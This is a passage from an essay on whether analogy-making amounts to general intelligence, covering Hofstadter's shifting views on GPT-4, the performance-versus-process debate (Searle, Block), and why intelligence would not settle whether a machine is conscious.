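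A year later, Hofstadter said in a podcast interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that machines might soon eclipse humanity. He wavered between thinking this would take five years and thinking it would take twenty. He had once expected computers to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. He still thought GPT-4 made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but the prospect of machines eclipsing humanity terrified him, and he thought about it every day.

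These judgments don't contradict each other, because GPT-4 was a much better model than GPT-3. But his theory hadn't prepared him for the second judgment. He was especially surprised that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. In Copycat, by contrast, concepts and descriptions keep adjusting each other. Commenters on the interview pointed out that a language model does have a kind of loop, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Even so, if GPT-4 could think deeply, a machine doesn't need Copycat's design to do so.

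The centrality claim did not predict whether language models would improve, because it is compatible with either outcome. Hofstadter can say that GPT-4 had learned to make analogies from text. If language models had never improved, he could have said that they lacked concepts.

Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a computer would need general intelligence to play championship chess, as a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter recalls. Programs later reached that level by searching through possible moves. He was wrong to infer general intelligence from one impressive ability, and it would be the same mistake to infer it from analogies alone.

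### Performance or process

Some people think that only the range and reliability of a machine's performance matter. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without inspecting their brains, so it seems unfair to demand more of a computer. Searle replies that the question is what we attribute to other people, not how we know they have it. That is a fair reply about understanding, but it has less force against someone who uses "intelligence" to mean competence.

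If only performance matters, a machine needn't make analogies as people do, and perhaps needn't make them at all. The sufficiency claim then becomes a prediction that any machine good at abstraction and analogy will also be good at nearly everything else. Small programs like CompressARC are already evidence against this prediction. By this standard, shortcuts matter only when they make a machine fail, as they probably did in many of the puzzles where Qwen3.5-27B passed some but not all of the ten tests.

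Others think that analogy-making must involve concepts tied to one's own experience and concerns. When the vacuum cleaner disappointed Hofstadter's daughter, he remembered a childhood disappointment of his own. A language model could match written accounts of the two events, but as far as anyone knows, it has never been disappointed. Mitchell similarly suspects that humanlike analogies might require a body. Searle doubts that even a body would be enough. If the room controlled a robot, he says, the signals from the robot's camera would reach him as more Chinese symbols, and he wouldn't know that he was moving its legs.

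On this view, the sufficiency claim is much more plausible, because a machine that could make analogies in the full sense would already perceive, remember and want things, which are most of the abilities the pure analogy-maker lacked. But test scores then provide almost no support for premise 3, because no letter puzzle or grid tests whether anything matters to the solver.

If general intelligence means competence, the performance view seems closer to the truth. The construction that settled the Unique Games Conjecture is just as good if its discovery meant nothing to the system that found it. But Block is right that the process matters. In practice, if two machines have the same score today, the one that relies on shortcuts will do worse when the puzzles change. A machine needs a process that carries over to new cases, whether or not it is the one people use.

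### Why intelligence would not settle consciousness

People who agreed that a machine was generally intelligent could still disagree about whether it was conscious, that is, whether it experienced anything. In his 2022 essay, Hofstadter allowed that networks combining language with sight, hearing and action might one day form genuinely flexible concepts, but said that this "still wouldn't amount to consciousness". He thought that a conscious system would have to know itself, including its habits, strengths and weaknesses, as well as people know themselves.

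By 2023, Hofstadter felt that something in the most advanced chatbots merited the word "I". Since then, according to Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious*, Marcus has published Hofstadter's response to a reader who was sure that a chatbot had shown signs of consciousness. Hofstadter has received many such emails. A comment on Marcus's newsletter explains that a chatbot's writing is weak evidence of consciousness because a system trained on some science fiction could produce the same text. This applies Block's point to consciousness. Answers to a letter puzzle can at least be judged better or worse, but a chatbot can print "I am afraid" just as easily whether or not it is true.

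Theories of consciousness don't settle the matter either. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes betting the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would clearly identify the brain's traces of consciousness by June 2023. By then, two main theories were still competing. Global neuronal workspace theory ties consciousness to making information available to many processes at once, which a program might be able to do. Integrated information theory ties it to how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary computer would have hardly any consciousness, whatever program it ran. The same machine could therefore count as conscious under one theory but not the other, however good its analogies were.

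Genetic Literacy Project's *Can AI chatbots feel* (2023) likewise rejects the assumption that being smart is the same as being conscious. It holds that a machine with the brain's connections and causal powers would be conscious, but that those powers would have to be built into the hardware, not just simulated. If that is right, a computer could be better than anyone at finding new relations between concepts and still experience nothing. Consciousness without much intelligence also seems possible, since a newborn baby presumably feels pain long before it can solve a puzzle.
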